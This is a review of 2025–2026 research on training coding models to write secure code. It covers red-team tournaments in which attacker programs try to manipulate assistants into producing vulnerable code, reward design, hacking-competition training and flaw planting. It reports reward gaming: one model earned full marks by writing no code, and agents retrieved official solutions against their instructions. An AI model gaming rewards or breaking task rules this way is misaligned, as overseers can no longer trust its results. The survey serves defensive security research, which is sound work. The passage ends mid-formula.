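Liu and colleagues developed PurpCode for a competition in which university teams attacked and defended coding assistants. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes the first edition. Amazon gave five defending teams an 8-billion-parameter coding model built for the event. Five attacking teams built programs that posed as users and tried to obtain vulnerable Python code or help with a cyberattack. The attackers could talk to the assistants but had no access to the model's weights.

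Each attacker held 200 conversations with each defender in every tournament, with at most five requests per conversation. Amazon's static analyser, CodeGuru, searched the code for vulnerabilities of at least medium severity. If it found none, three security experts decided by majority vote whether the assistant had helped with something malicious.

An attacker could have repeated one successful trick, so Amazon multiplied the attack success rate by a measure of how varied the successful attacks were. A defender could have refused everything, so Amazon also tested the assistants on harmless tasks and calculated:

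defender's score = share of attacks resisted × (utility / 100)⁴

Utility is performance on the harmless tasks as a percentage of the original model's, with a maximum of 100. Because the score uses the fourth power of utility, even a small loss of utility lowers it considerably. In the first tournament in January 2025, one team resisted 87.1% of attacks, but its utility of 74.7 reduced its score to 27.1. Another team resisted only 50.3% but ranked higher because its assistant was as useful as the original model.

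The best defender in that tournament resisted 90.1% of attacks with no loss of utility. Across all five defenders, the attackers succeeded in 1,554 of 5,000 conversations, or 31%. In 967 of these, the assistant wrote vulnerable code, and in the other 587 it helped with a cyberattack. Amazon passed annotated conversations back to the teams, and several defenders used their assistants' failures to generate new training examples. ProSec also turns a model's failures into training data, but the attackers in the tournament adapted between rounds.

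After two more tournaments and a final, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign team behind PurpCode was the best defender and Purdue University's PurCL was the best attacker, according to Amazon Science's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI*. ProSec also comes largely from Purdue, and its developers published the code under the PurCL name.

Winning this contest shows that an assistant resists determined manipulation, which only partly overlaps with writing safe code for honest users. Attackers could push for an insecure design over several turns, and a defender could earn the point by refusing. The utility tests included realistic programming tasks, but an AI judge graded those answers without running the code.

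The second edition of the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, in 2026, moved closer to current practice. It tests agents on software projects with many steps, while the first edition set single coding tasks, according to University of Washington's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge returns with Nova Forge access for competing teams*. Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge* lists six rounds from March to August and a final in September. Under the rules in Amazon Science's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, the winners are to be announced in October.

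### Attack data without attack training

In both ProSec and PurpCode, a separate model creates the difficult requests. The model in training learns to write better code from its own insecure code or from rules about such code. It never practises breaking into software, and PurpCode rewards it for refusing to help with attacks. The Nova challenge also separated these roles, with the attacking programs and the models learning to resist them belonging to different teams.

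These results show that a model can learn to write code with fewer recognisable flaws without learning to exploit them. They do not show whether exploit practice would help further, because none of the experiments compares a model trained on attack tasks with an otherwise identical model that was not.

### Using the findings without retraining

Red-team findings can also help while a model is running, which makes them useful to companies that can't change its weights. In *BlueCodeAgent*, Guo, Nie and colleagues (2026) built a system that stores examples from automated red-teaming. To judge a request or a piece of code, it retrieves the three most similar examples and has a model summarise them as rules. If it flags a possible vulnerability in code, it also writes a test and runs it in an isolated environment. The system detects problems but doesn't write safer code.

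The researchers report an average improvement of 14.7% in F1 score with GPT-4o across four tasks. F1 combines the share of real problems found with the share of alarms that were correct. Most of the gain came from recognising biased requests, malicious requests and prompt injection. For vulnerable code, F1 rose only from 0.64 to 0.68 with GPT-4o and from 0.75 to 0.77 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Even the higher GPT-4o score is poor. The test had 140 vulnerable and 140 safe pieces of code, so a program that called everything vulnerable would score 0.67. With BlueCodeAgent, GPT-4o caught 128 of the vulnerable pieces, up from 121, but it raised false alarms on 109 of the safe ones, so a programmer would soon learn to ignore its warnings. Claude's false alarms fell from 54 to 50. Both models are old, and a stronger one might make better use of the rules.

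SecureForge uses the findings to prevent flaws in new code. Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SecureForge*, looked for ordinary Python requests that led current models to write vulnerable code, then generated variations on them. A language model rewords a request, and the program estimates how often each version produces a flaw. It always accepts a new version that fails at least as often as the old one. Otherwise it accepts the new version with probability

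p_fail(new) / p_fail(old)

A rewording that lowers the failure rate from 40% to 20% therefore has a 50% chance of being accepted. Occasionally moving to easier requests lets the search reach new kinds of task while still spending most of its time on difficult ones. The process produced 80,000 requests.

A second program uses these requests to improve the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. It tries a set of instructions, examines the flaws in the resulting code, and revises the instructions to prevent them, without changing the models' weights.

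The researchers tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several other models on 250 requests kept out of this process. When they asked for secure code and named the relevant weaknesses, the models still wrote vulnerable code 23% of the time on average. In 12.7% of cases, the code was vulnerable but passed its functional tests. Xu, Wu and colleagues had obtained better results by naming weaknesses, but SecureForge's requests are harder because the researchers chose ones that had already produced flaws. For the same reason, the 23% figure does not estimate how often models write vulnerable code in everyday programming.

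The improved instructions reduced vulnerabilities by up to 48%, with little or no loss on the functional tests. They also raised the share of code that was both secure and working by up to 13.5% on 203 tasks taken from programmers' real conversations with coding agents. These tasks were not used in the optimisation, so the instructions must generalise beyond the synthetic requests.

Einstein and colleagues used the same static analyser to guide the optimisation and to evaluate the results, which is also a weakness of ProSec's evidence. They tested the instructions only on single requests for Python code, so the effect on an agent working through a large project is unknown. Preparing the instructions costs about $150 on average, and a developer may have to repeat the process for each model.

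## Rewarding models for code that passes security tests

Training that rewards secure code makes small open models write more of it. The published gains are modest, and in some experiments more than half of the improvement came from models writing more code that works rather than from their working code becoming safer.

Functional tests alone can't reward a model for adding the path check to the download function, so another scoring method has to assess the security of thousands of attempts. The model will learn to do whatever scores well, even where the scoring is wrong. For example, PurpCode's model at first earned full marks by writing no code.

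### Three kinds of judge

In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) give three reasons why static analysers are poorly suited to scoring code during training. Each analyser detects only a fixed set of weaknesses in a fixed set of languages. Thorough analysers such as CodeQL are slow to run on the thousands of attempts that each training step produces. Many also need code that compiles, but a training task may ask for a single function, which may not compile on its own.

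An analyser may also find nothing to penalise. In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) added a security score from the Python analyser Bandit to a functional score. Bandit reported no flaws in their small evaluation, so the pilot can't show whether the security score helped. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses an analyser without training the model. Its harness runs the analyser after each new line, deletes any code it flags, and tells the model why.

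A trained detector is a model that reads code and predicts whether it is vulnerable. It can handle code fragments and many kinds of weakness, but it has to infer from the text alone what the program would do.

Running a test shows what the program does. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, a system that runs such tests. For the download function, an attacking model would write a script that requests a marker file outside the folder, and the system would record the response. A separate verifier would then decide whether the record shows a violation. The system throws out misleading scripts, such as one that opens the marker file itself and reports a leak. The verifier's job is easier because it works from records of execution, from which GPT-5.2 gave the right verdict 88% of the time, compared with 61% from source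 code.

Le and colleagues compared four judges by having GPT-5.4-mini revise its code over five rounds with feedback from one judge at a time. Hidden tests then measured how many programs both worked and were secure:

| Judge | Rise in programs the judge approved (points) | Rise in programs that passed the hidden tests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 33.3 | 25.2 |
| CodeQL | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| Language model reading the source code | 16.0 | 0 |
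| Language model writing tests and their expected results | 11.8 | −1.7 |

Scores from the last two judges improved steadily, but the hidden tests did not show the same progress. That experiment involved revision rather than training, but reinforcement learning showed a similar pattern. Le and colleagues trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on rewards from a static analyser, a learned scorer or FALCON. Every model improved on the reward it was trained on. Of the three rewards, FALCON's led to the best results on separate tests, and combining it with either of the others improved them further.

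During training, FALCON withholds the security reward only when one of its fixed rules detects a violation, so that correct code is rarely penalised. As a result, a vulnerable program still receives the full security reward if the attacks miss its flaw.

### SecCoderX: a flaw detector as the judge

SecCoderX, developed by Wu and colleagues, is the published method that most directly uses flaw-finding to teach models to avoid flaws. It uses collections of real flaws and their fixes both to create coding tasks and to train the judge that scores the model's code.

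Gemini 2.5 Pro creates each task from a vulnerable piece of code. It proposes projects in which the code might occur, then writes an ordinary programming request likely to lead to the same flaw. This produced about 24,000 requests covering 24 kinds of weakness in five languages.

The judge starts as Qwen3-8B, a small open model. For code already labelled vulnerable or safe, GPT-4.1 explains what the code does, which weaknesses it might have, and whether each is present. Qwen3-8B learns from these explanations through supervised fine-tuning, then goes through reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts. When it later judges an attempt, it is given the weakness that the request was meant to provoke, so it can check for that weakness instead of searching for any possible one.

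The writing model's reward is:

r = r_format + r_vul + r_length + r_vul × r_length × (1 + r_structure)

The term r_format is 1 if the answer is correctly formatted, and r_vul is 2 if the detector finds no flaw and 0 otherwise. The other two terms compare the answer with what the model wrote before training. The length term, r_length, is 1 if the answer has between 30% fewer and 50% more lines, −0.5 if it has 30% to 50% fewer, and −2 otherwise. The structure term, r_structure, ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the two programs' syntax is.

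For example, a secure answer with about the same length as the original and a structural similarity of 0.8 gets a reward of 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1.8 = 7.6. A vulnerable answer of the same length gets 2. An empty answer contains no flaw, but it gets 1 + 2 − 2 + 2 × (−2) × 1 = −3, so the model isn't rewarded for writing nothing.

SecCoderX uses these rules instead of functional tests, which would have taken a lot of work to write for 24,000 requests, but the rules can give good code a low score. Adding the path check lengthens the download function from three lines to five, a 67% increase, so the correct fix would score no better than an empty answer. SecCoderX avoids this case by discarding tasks whose original answer has fewer than five lines.

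The main measure is the effective safety rate, which counts each secure answer in proportion to how well it works. Averaged over two benchmarks, it rose from 20.0% to 21.9% for CodeLlama 7B, from 28.4% to 31.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder 3B and from 32.5% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. The reported improvement of about 10% is relative; the absolute gains are 1.9 to 3.5 percentage points. On CyberSecEval, where a language model judged whether the code worked, the three models gained 4.9, 3.0 and 5.3 points, in the same order. On CWEval, which runs tests, they changed by −0.9, +3.9 and +1.4 points.

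To find out which parts of the reward mattered, Wu and colleagues removed them one at a time when training the 7B Qwen model:

| Reward | Secure answers | Functional score | Effective safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.6% | 57.3% | 32.5% |
| Full reward | 54.0% | 56.3% | 35.8% |
| Without the detector's verdict | 48.1% | 59.7% | 33.2% |
| Without the length rule | 48.3% | 57.1% | 33.5% |
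| Without the structure rule | 56.0% | 50.8% | 36.4% |
| Without the format rule | 55.4% | 54.6% | 36.4% |

Removing the detector's verdict eliminated nearly all of the security gain, so detection skill did improve code writing. The length rule mattered almost as much, perhaps because it kept the model to small repairs of its usual answer.

The detector achieved this even though it classified programs poorly. Its average F1 score was 67.9%, slightly above GPT-4.1's 66.3%. But if half the programs in each test were vulnerable, as one would expect of sets built from flaws and their fixes, labeling every program vulnerable would score 66.7%. On the same assumption, the detector's published scores imply that it flagged about 81% of vulnerable programs and 59% of safe ones. A safe program would then receive the security reward 41% of the time and a vulnerable one 19% of the time. Over many attempts,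 that difference can still teach a model to write safer code.

A better detector might therefore help train a model to write much safer code. Wu and colleagues found that the detector had an F1 score of 57.7% before training. Training it on labels alone lowered the score to 53.8%, while training it on labels with explanations raised it to 62.6%. Reinforcement learning brought it to 67.9%, or 64.0% when the detector wasn't given the weakness to look for. These scores measure only detection, so showing that better detection leads to safer code would require training the same code-writing model with each version of the detector.

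### Detection and writing in one model

SecCoderX uses one model to find flaws and trains another to write code. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SRCode, a method that trains a single model to do both. It first fine-tunes the model to detect and repair vulnerabilities, then uses reinforcement learning on code-writing tasks.

The second stage uses an unusually detailed reward. A teacher model marks the tokens that make the code secure, such as those in a bounds check, and each marked token receives a small bonus. If the teacher finds a vulnerability, it spreads a penalty over the whole program. This method identifies which line earned the reward, which a single score for a long program does not, but the quality of the training is limited by the teacher's judgement.

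The table shows the share of CWEval's C and C++ tasks that Qwen2.5-Coder 7B solved both correctly and securely:

| Training | Correct and secure |
|---|---|
| None | 28.9% |
| Detection and repair only | 32.7% |
| Detection and repair, then ordinary rewards | 30.8% |
| Detection and repair, then token-level rewards | 38.5% |

Practice at detecting and repairing flaws seems to have helped the model write code, even before it was rewarded for writing it. But the scores are consistent with a test of 52 tasks. If the test was that size, the gain is two tasks and the drop with ordinary rewards is one. The same training stage also raised the share of secure code on CodeLMSec from 75.9% to 85.9%, although that benchmark doesn't check whether the code works. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of detection and repair, so the benefit may have come from practice at writing fixes.

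### What secure agents do differently

*SecureVibe*, from Microsoft Research and three universities, trains agents that work in whole projects. Before designing the training, the researchers compared how GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.5 35B, an open model that writes less secure code, worked on SusVibes in the same harness. They checked whether each model planned for a security risk, added a protection, and tested it. On tasks where both models' code worked, Qwen was less than half as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to plan or test for the relevant security risk. It tended to stop once the feature worked.

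The researchers then looked at 166 working solutions by GPT-5.6 Sol alone. Passing the security tests correlated with planning for the actual flaw (0.29), protecting against it (0.47) and testing for it (0.20). General security activity did not help, and security testing of any kind had a correlation of −0.19 with passing. For example, an agent writing the download function might test for overlong file names but never try a path that leaves the folder.

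These correlations don't prove that planning or testing makes code safer. Harder tasks may lead to more general testing, and adding the right protection is almost the same as writing secure code. GPT-5.6 Sol also labelled the behaviours, including its own. Still, the comparison gave the researchers specific habits to teach.

### Four training tasks and a reward

The first stage of SecureVibe is supervised fine-tuning of Qwen 3.5 35B on four kinds of task:

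- writing a feature from an ordinary description
- writing a feature when the request also names the relevant weakness or describes the flaw
- reading a description and identifying which weaknesses the feature is likely to have
- writing a security test that distinguishes a vulnerable version from a secure one

The last task resembles offensive work, because a test that fails only on the vulnerable version is a proof of vulnerability. The examples came from MiniMax M2.7, a larger open model. The researchers kept code that passed both functional and security tests, plans that named the right weakness, and tests that distinguished the two versions. Of the 1,648 examples, 95 were plans and 110 were tests.

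The second stage uses reinforcement learning with this reward:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| The agent submits no patch | −1 |
| The patch cannot be applied | −0.75 |
| The code fails the functional tests | −0.5 |
| The code works but fails the security tests | 0.5 |
| The code passes both | 1 |

As in PurpCode, training compares each attempt with others at the same task. If four attempts earn 1, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, their advantages are about 1.1, 0.2, 0.2 and −1.6, so training reinforces the secure solution most. If none is secure and the rewards are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, the two vulnerable solutions that work get advantages of 1 each, and the model learns to write working code that still has the flaw. If all four attempts work but are vulnerable, the rewards are identical and training skips the task, so a model that always omits the path check would not learn to add it from this reward.

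The model therefore has to produce secure solutions by chance before the reward can favour them. During training, about 30% of attempts at AutoBaxBench, a set of web application tasks, passed both kinds of test. Only about 15% did on PatchEval-Gen, where the tasks are to add features to existing projects. If the chance were 15% on every PatchEval-Gen task, about half of all groups of four attempts would contain no secure solution.

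### Hints for tasks the model rarely solves

The hint-guided version of SecureVibe gives the model more to learn from when secure solutions are rare. The model attempts a task from the ordinary request. A second copy of it, acting as teacher, reads the same attempt together with a security hint. At each token, training moves the model's predictions towards the teacher's:

L = Σ D( π(· | request, hint, code so far) ‖ π(· | request, code so far) )

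Here π is the model's probability for each possible next token, and D measures how far apart the two sets of predictions are. With a hint about file paths, the teacher gives a higher probability to a line that resolves the path, and the model learns to do so without the hint. The model gets a signal at every token, even if the finished code fails. The full version adds this signal to the ordinary reward.

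Hints that only named the kind of weakness barely improved security. The most detailed hints, which gave inputs that would trigger the flaw and described how secure code should respond, helped more, and the researchers used those. Xu, Wu and colleagues had found that the catalogue names alone were nearly enough on short tasks, but in a large project, a model may be able to describe path traversal and still fail to identify which of its own lines allows it.

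### Safer code or more working code?

A model's code can become less secure even as more of it works. After researchers fine-tuned Qwen only on solutions that passed both functional and security tests, its FuncPass on PatchEval-Gen rose from 58.3% to 62.0%, but its SecPass fell from 13.3% to 9.3%. The secure share of its working code therefore fell from 23% (13.3 / 58.3) to 15% (9.3 / 62.0).

The researchers attribute the harm to the model copying how the examples built features without learning to look for security risks. This is plausible, since a finished program doesn't show why a particular line resolves a path. But the same training raised the secure share on AutoBaxBench from 55% to 58%.

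The planning and testing tasks had their clearest effect on AutoBaxBench. Fine-tuning on a similar number of coding examples without those tasks left the secure share at 55%, compared with 68% when they were included. On PatchEval-Gen, the four-task mixture alone did not beat the untrained model, and even the hint-guided version gained only two secure solutions per hundred tasks.

The table compares the untrained model with the finished versions. "Unseen" means that the task involves a CWE number absent from the training data.

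| Test | Version | FuncPass | SecPass | Secure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchEval-Gen | Hint-guided | 58.3% → 60.0% | 13.3% → 15.3% | 23% → 26% |
| AutoBaxBench | Reward only | 33.7% → 51.0% | 18.5% → 33.9% | 55% → 67% |
| SusVibes, unseen | Hint-guided | 20.5% → 38.5% | 7.7% → 19.2% | 37.5% → 50% |
| BaxBench, unseen | Reward only | 31.4% → 39.3% | 10.7% → 17.9% | 34% → 45% |
| BaxBench, unseen | Hint-guided | 31.4% → 40.0% | 10.7% → 13.6% | 34% → 34% |

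On the unseen SusVibes tasks, SecPass rose by 11.5 points. If the secure share had stayed at 37.5%, the 18-point rise in working code would have added 0.375 × 18 ≈ 6.7 points. The other 4.8 came from a higher secure share. By the same calculation, more working code accounts for about 9.4 of the 15.4 points gained on AutoBaxBench. On BaxBench, it accounts for 2.7 of the reward-only version's 7.1-point gain and all of the hint-guided version's gain.

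The first two rows deserve less weight than the others because the finished versions may have been trained on those tasks. The paper describes the tasks as held out, but its appendix lists the same numbers of tasks, 100 and 420, for the second stage of training. SusVibes and BaxBench were not used in training. The reward-only version raised FuncPass by 8.2 points and SecPass by 6.9 on the full BaxBench, and raised FuncPass by 13.6 points on the full SusVibes. The hint-guided version raised SecPass by an average of 4.8 points across the two benchmarks.

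"Unseen" weaknesses can still resemble ones in the training data. The data did not include the CWE number for unsafe file uploads, but it did include path traversal, which has much in common with them.

Qwen also improved at general coding. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests ordinary bug fixing, rose from 60.9% to 65.0% after fine-tuning, and the finished versions scored 63.4% and 64.7%. Examples from a larger model would probably make Qwen a better programmer regardless of what they taught it about security. This is consistent with a large share of the gains coming from working code.

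### Teaching the habit without a reward

In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) used only supervised fine-tuning to try to teach a reasoning model the habit of looking for security weaknesses. A teacher model, DeepSeek R1, solved 1,327 ordinary programming problems with instructions to list possible weaknesses, draft the code, and then check and revise it. The student model was trained on the problems and the teacher's reasoning but not the instructions, so it learned to reason that way unprompted.

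After training, the share of QwQ 32B's code that was both correct and secure rose from 48.2% to 62.2% on CWEval and from 18.4% to 22.0% on BaxBench. Giving the model the same instruction without the training produced 60.7% on CWEval but no gain on BaxBench.

The researchers then repeated the training with problems that had little to do with security:

| Training problems | Change in correct and secure code (points) | Change in secure share (points) |
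|---|---|---|
| Security-relevant | +14.0 | +30.0 |
| Practical, not security-relevant | +7.6 | +25.9 |
| Competitive programming puzzles | −2.3 | +7.5 |

Training on practical problems with no obvious danger still produced most of the improvement in the share of secure code. The teacher followed the same security instruction on all three sets, so the model learned to check for risks on every set. The result supports the view that models have already learned many of the defences and need practice in applying them. The puzzles helped much less, perhaps because a self-contained puzzle has little to protect, so the teacher had to invent risks.

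Telling the teacher which weakness each problem involved made its answers better but its reasoning worse as training material. The reasoning no longer showed how to look for the weakness, so the model trained on it didn't learn to do so. SecureVibe's hints partly avoid this problem because the model writes each attempt without seeing them.

### Faulty tests and lost function

Even when tests are run on the code, they can give the wrong reward. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *AuraForge* that human-written security tests often reject secure code because it differs from the original fix. For example, a test may require a web page to refuse an unauthorised visitor when redirecting the visitor is just as safe. AuraForge generates tests that check whether an attack succeeds rather than how the code stops it, which cut wrongful rejections by 83%. A small Qwen model gained 19.7 points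 on FuncPass and 6.2 on SecPass when trained with the new tests, compared with 14.9 and 4.4 when trained with human-written ones.

Generated tests need checking too. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), language models wrote extra tests for ordinary bug fixes, and 61.9% of those tests failed on the correct fix. AuraForge accepts a set of tests only after running it on both the vulnerable and the fixed versions of the code.

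An agent can also pass good tests without solving the task. Wang and colleagues examined 5,174 SusVibes runs for AuraForge and found that agents had retrieved the official solution in 16% of them, mostly from the repository's history, although the instructions forbade it. Rewarding such runs would teach a model to search for answers. AuraForge deletes the history and any installed copies of the solution, and adds the security tests only after the agent has finished.

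Rewards and hints that stress security can also make a model's code less likely to work. SecureVibe's hint-guided stage lowered FuncPass from 62.0% to 60.0% on PatchEval-Gen and from 47.7% to 46.8% on AutoBaxBench. The researchers attribute both drops to too much attention to security. After SecPI training, QwQ 32B's score on LiveCodeBench, a general programming test, fell from 59.4% to 52.6%, although two of the other three models improved slightly.

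How a developer combines the scores can limit this damage. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, warn against weighted sums in which a good score from an approximate judge makes up for failed tests. If functionality and security each count for half the reward, a download function that refuses every request gets 0.5, the same as one that serves any file on the disk. SecureVibe's reward gives the useless function −0.5 and the vulnerable one 0.5, so security can raise the score only if the code works.

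## Training models to find, exploit and plant flaws

Several research groups have trained open models on attack and repair tasks, and the models became better at the tasks they practised. None of the groups covered here then gave its model an ordinary programming request and checked the new code for flaws. But their studies suggest that security skills often don't spread far beyond the tasks used in training.

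### Learning from hacking competitions

People who enter capture-the-flag competitions often publish accounts of how they solved a challenge. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned 6,188 of these accounts into training material without running any of the challenges. One copy of the language model DeepSeek-V3 played the contestant and typed commands, while another played the computer and generated plausible responses. Only the second copy had the published solution, and it could give a short hint when the contestant was stuck. The researchers used 9,464 of the attempts that ended with the right flag for supervised fine-tuning.

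The trained models attempted 323 challenges from three collections, aimed at high-school students, university students and professionals. After training, Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, solved 108 challenges (33.4%), up from 71 (22.0%). It solved 82.4% of the high-school challenges but only 13.5% of the university ones.

The same team soon replaced the invented computer with a real one. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) packaged 658 challenges from a teaching archive at Arizona State University so that models could attempt them in isolated containers. After training on only 486 successful attempts, Qwen3 32B solved 103 of the 323 test challenges, five fewer than after training on Cyber-Zero's 9,464 examples.

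Real execution seems to produce better training examples than simulation. On the school-level challenges, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 60.4% before training and 71.4% after training on the 486 real attempts. It scored 58.2% after training on roughly 950 simulated attempts, which covered a tenth of the Cyber-Zero challenges. The two datasets cover different challenges, so real execution may not explain the whole gap.

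Both studies tested only hacking, but Cyber-Zero also examines the other direction, whether training on coding improves hacking. Zhuo and colleagues tested SWE-agent-LM, a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to fix ordinary software bugs. The 7-billion-parameter version solved none of the hacking challenges. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 12.7%, while a general-purpose Qwen2.5 model of the same size solved 23.2%. The researchers concluded that debugging skills don't transfer to security.

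Their later results suggest a milder conclusion, that practice at fixing bugs gave the models no advantage in hacking but did little lasting harm. The smaller bug-fixing model had failed largely because it didn't follow instructions. After Cyber-Zero training, it scored 16.7%, compared with 16.8% for the general-purpose model after the same training. At the larger size, the scores were 26.3% and 27.9%. Transfer from hacking to coding could still work differently.

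Zhuo and three co-authors later made a general case for such training in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026). They argue that AI agents are changing the cost of attacks, so defenders can't rely only on safeguards built into the models. Agents that learn to hack in controlled environments could help defenders predict what attackers will do, even if the training doesn't make those agents write safer code.

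### Mixing coding with security tasks

In *Feyospace-v1*, Li, W and colleagues (2026), an independent team of seven, trained models on both ordinary coding and security work. They collected 28,177 successful runs on ordinary coding tasks and 136,092 on security and hardware tasks. In the largest group of security tasks, the model had to write a proof of vulnerability for a publicly recorded flaw. Other tasks came from hacking competitions, the history of the Linux kernel, exploit development and physical devices.

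The team checked each run by executing it, then had a language model look for signs of cheating, such as finding the official fix or tampering with the grader. About 6% of the runs that had solved their task failed this second check, and another 9% needed further review.

Li and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, on three open models. The table shows the results on CyberGym and on three sets of competition challenges combined:

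| Starting model | CyberGym | Hacking competitions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 9.8% → 51.3% | 33.2% → 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.5% → 63.2% | 45.5% → 52.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29.1% → 50.1% | 28.3% → 40.1% |

The first model also guessed less after training. In a sample of 200 CyberGym tasks, it submitted more than one candidate input on 49 before training and on 7 afterwards. The researchers read the runs and concluded that it had learned to work out a suitable input before submitting, instead of using the grader's feedback to search for one.

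The improvement did not extend to complete exploits. On ExploitBench, none of the three trained models reached either of the two highest tiers. Li and colleagues then trained a larger model only on the exploit-building examples. This raised the share of the benchmark's capabilities that the model demonstrated from 13.0% to 19.1%, but it still didn't reach those two tiers. A model can therefore become much better at triggering flaws without learning to take control of a program, even though both are offensive skills and the second builds on the first, and writing safe code has less in common with either.

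Models with fewer than about 300 billion parameters learned well from examples by teacher models that wrote out their reasoning in detail, but poorly from examples by stronger teachers whose reasoning was terse. The researchers think the smaller models copied the terse style but could not fill in the missing steps.

Ordinary coding made up 17% of the training runs, but the evaluation doesn't show whether the models became better programmers or whether their code became safer. Even a test of their code would not have isolated the effect of the attack tasks, because Li and colleagues trained no version on the coding runs alone. The evaluation covers only flaw reproduction, competitions, exploit building and resistance to misuse. In the misuse tests, the trained models complied with harmful requests more often than the originals in five of six comparisons.

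### Planting flaws to teach repair

Public records supply a limited number of flaws for training, and rebuilding the old software around each one takes work. In *CyberForge*, researchers from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two universities instead used AI agents to plant new flaws in copies of real C and C++ projects (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026). A project qualified only if its own tests ran automatically and all passed five times in a row.

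Deciding whether a planted flaw is real takes more than running those tests. Datasets for ordinary bug fixing often accept a planted bug if it makes a test fail. A security flaw should do the opposite and leave normal behaviour intact, since a flaw that breaks the tests would be easy to notice. CyberForge therefore uses a rule that can be written as:

A = T × P_altered × (1 − P_original)

T is 1 if the altered project passes all its tests, P_altered is 1 if the proof of vulnerability triggers on the altered version, and P_original is 1 if it triggers on the original. Each is otherwise 0. The researchers accept a flaw only if A is 1.

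The download function shows why the rule needs all three terms. If an agent removes the path check, ordinary downloads still work. A request for the marker file outside the folder succeeds on the altered version and fails on the original, so the flaw is accepted. If the agent also breaks ordinary downloads, T is 0. If the request retrieves the marker file from both versions, it exploits something other than the planted flaw, so the last term is 0.

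The researchers accepted only 1,034 flaws from the agents' 16,172 attempts, covering 80 projects and 63 kinds of weakness. In one experiment, an agent working in a single pass produced code that compiled and passed the tests in 68.2% of attempts, but none of its flaws met the full rule for acceptance. A more elaborate process, which traced how outside data reached the flaw and retried after failures, raised the acceptance rate to 7.5%. Without the requirement to trigger the flaw, the dataset would have included many changes that only looked dangerous.

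The rule probably also rejects some real flaws. The most common failure was a proof that never triggered, and an agent can fail to trigger a flaw that a better attacker could. The accepted flaws are therefore probably easier to demonstrate than average. Lbath and colleagues found that the planted changes were spread across functions much as real security fixes are. This is evidence that the changes are realistic in one respect, but it doesn't show that the agents make the same kinds of mistakes as programmers.

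### What the repair training achieved

The models trained on CyberForge practised repairing flaws, not planting them. Two teacher models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma 4 31B, tried to fix the planted flaws, and the researchers fine-tuned three sizes of Gemma 4 on the successful attempts. The table shows the share of flaws each size repaired on two benchmarks before and after fine-tuning on GPT-5.4-mini's successful fixes. SEC-bench has 150 real flaws in C and C++ projects, and PatchEval has 230 in Go, JavaScript and Python.

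| Model | SEC-bench | PatchEval, strict scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.0% → 9.3% | 2.6% → 9.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8.7% → 16.7% | 3.9% → 12.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 58.0% → 72.7% | 12.2% → 14.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (teacher) | 74.0% | 13.0% |

The largest student repaired about 109 flaws on SEC-bench, up from 87, nearly matching its teacher. It also improved to 64.7% when it learned only from its own successful repairs, so part of the gain came from the selected tasks rather than from a stronger model's knowledge.

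The PatchEval results show that the skill carried over to languages absent from the training data. For the 31B model, however, the gain comes to about six more repairs out of 230. The 12B model gained much more, and Lbath and colleagues' analysis of its behaviour suggests why. They split the SEC-bench score into two parts:

score = c × q_checked + (1 − c) × q_unchecked

Here c is the share of tasks in which the agent ran a check after changing the code. The other two terms are the agent's success rates with and without such a check. For the 12B model, training raised c from 20.7% to 82.7%, while q_checked barely changed. Its score rose because it tested its work more often instead of making edit after edit without a check. The 31B model already checked its edits in 92.7% of tasks, and its score rose mainly because q_checked increased by 10.1 percentage points.

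The 12B model therefore mostly learned a general habit of testing its changes, while the 31B model became better at the repairs themselves. That habit should help in other programming work, and it may be one way security training leads to safer new code. But an agent that tests its download function only with legitimate requests will still miss the path flaw.

Training on a small amount of data made the 12B model worse at repairing the SEC-bench flaws, but more data helped. With 220 training runs, the model repaired 3.6% of the flaws, less than half its original rate. With 440 runs it repaired 12.1%, and with 880 it repaired 16.0%. A developer who tried only a small amount of this training might wrongly conclude that it doesn't work.

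Lbath and colleagues tested the student models only on repairing flaws. Researchers could test whether that skill carries over to writing secure code by giving the original and trained models code-writing tasks made from the same flaws, as SecureVibe does.

### An attacker and a reviewer that train together

In CyberForge, the planted flaws stay the same throughout training. In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues at Amazon (2026) instead trained one set of models to write flawed patches and another to review them, so the flaws changed as each side adapted to the other's improvements.

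Each round starts with a real application, a development task and a patch that completes it. The attacker edits the patch. In about 70% of rounds, it has to introduce a flaw of a given kind at a place the researchers have already tested. In the rest, it makes a harmless edit of similar size. The attacker writes both versions, so the reviewer can't succeed just by recognising code from a model. The attacker's reward is:

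R = F × (1 − q)

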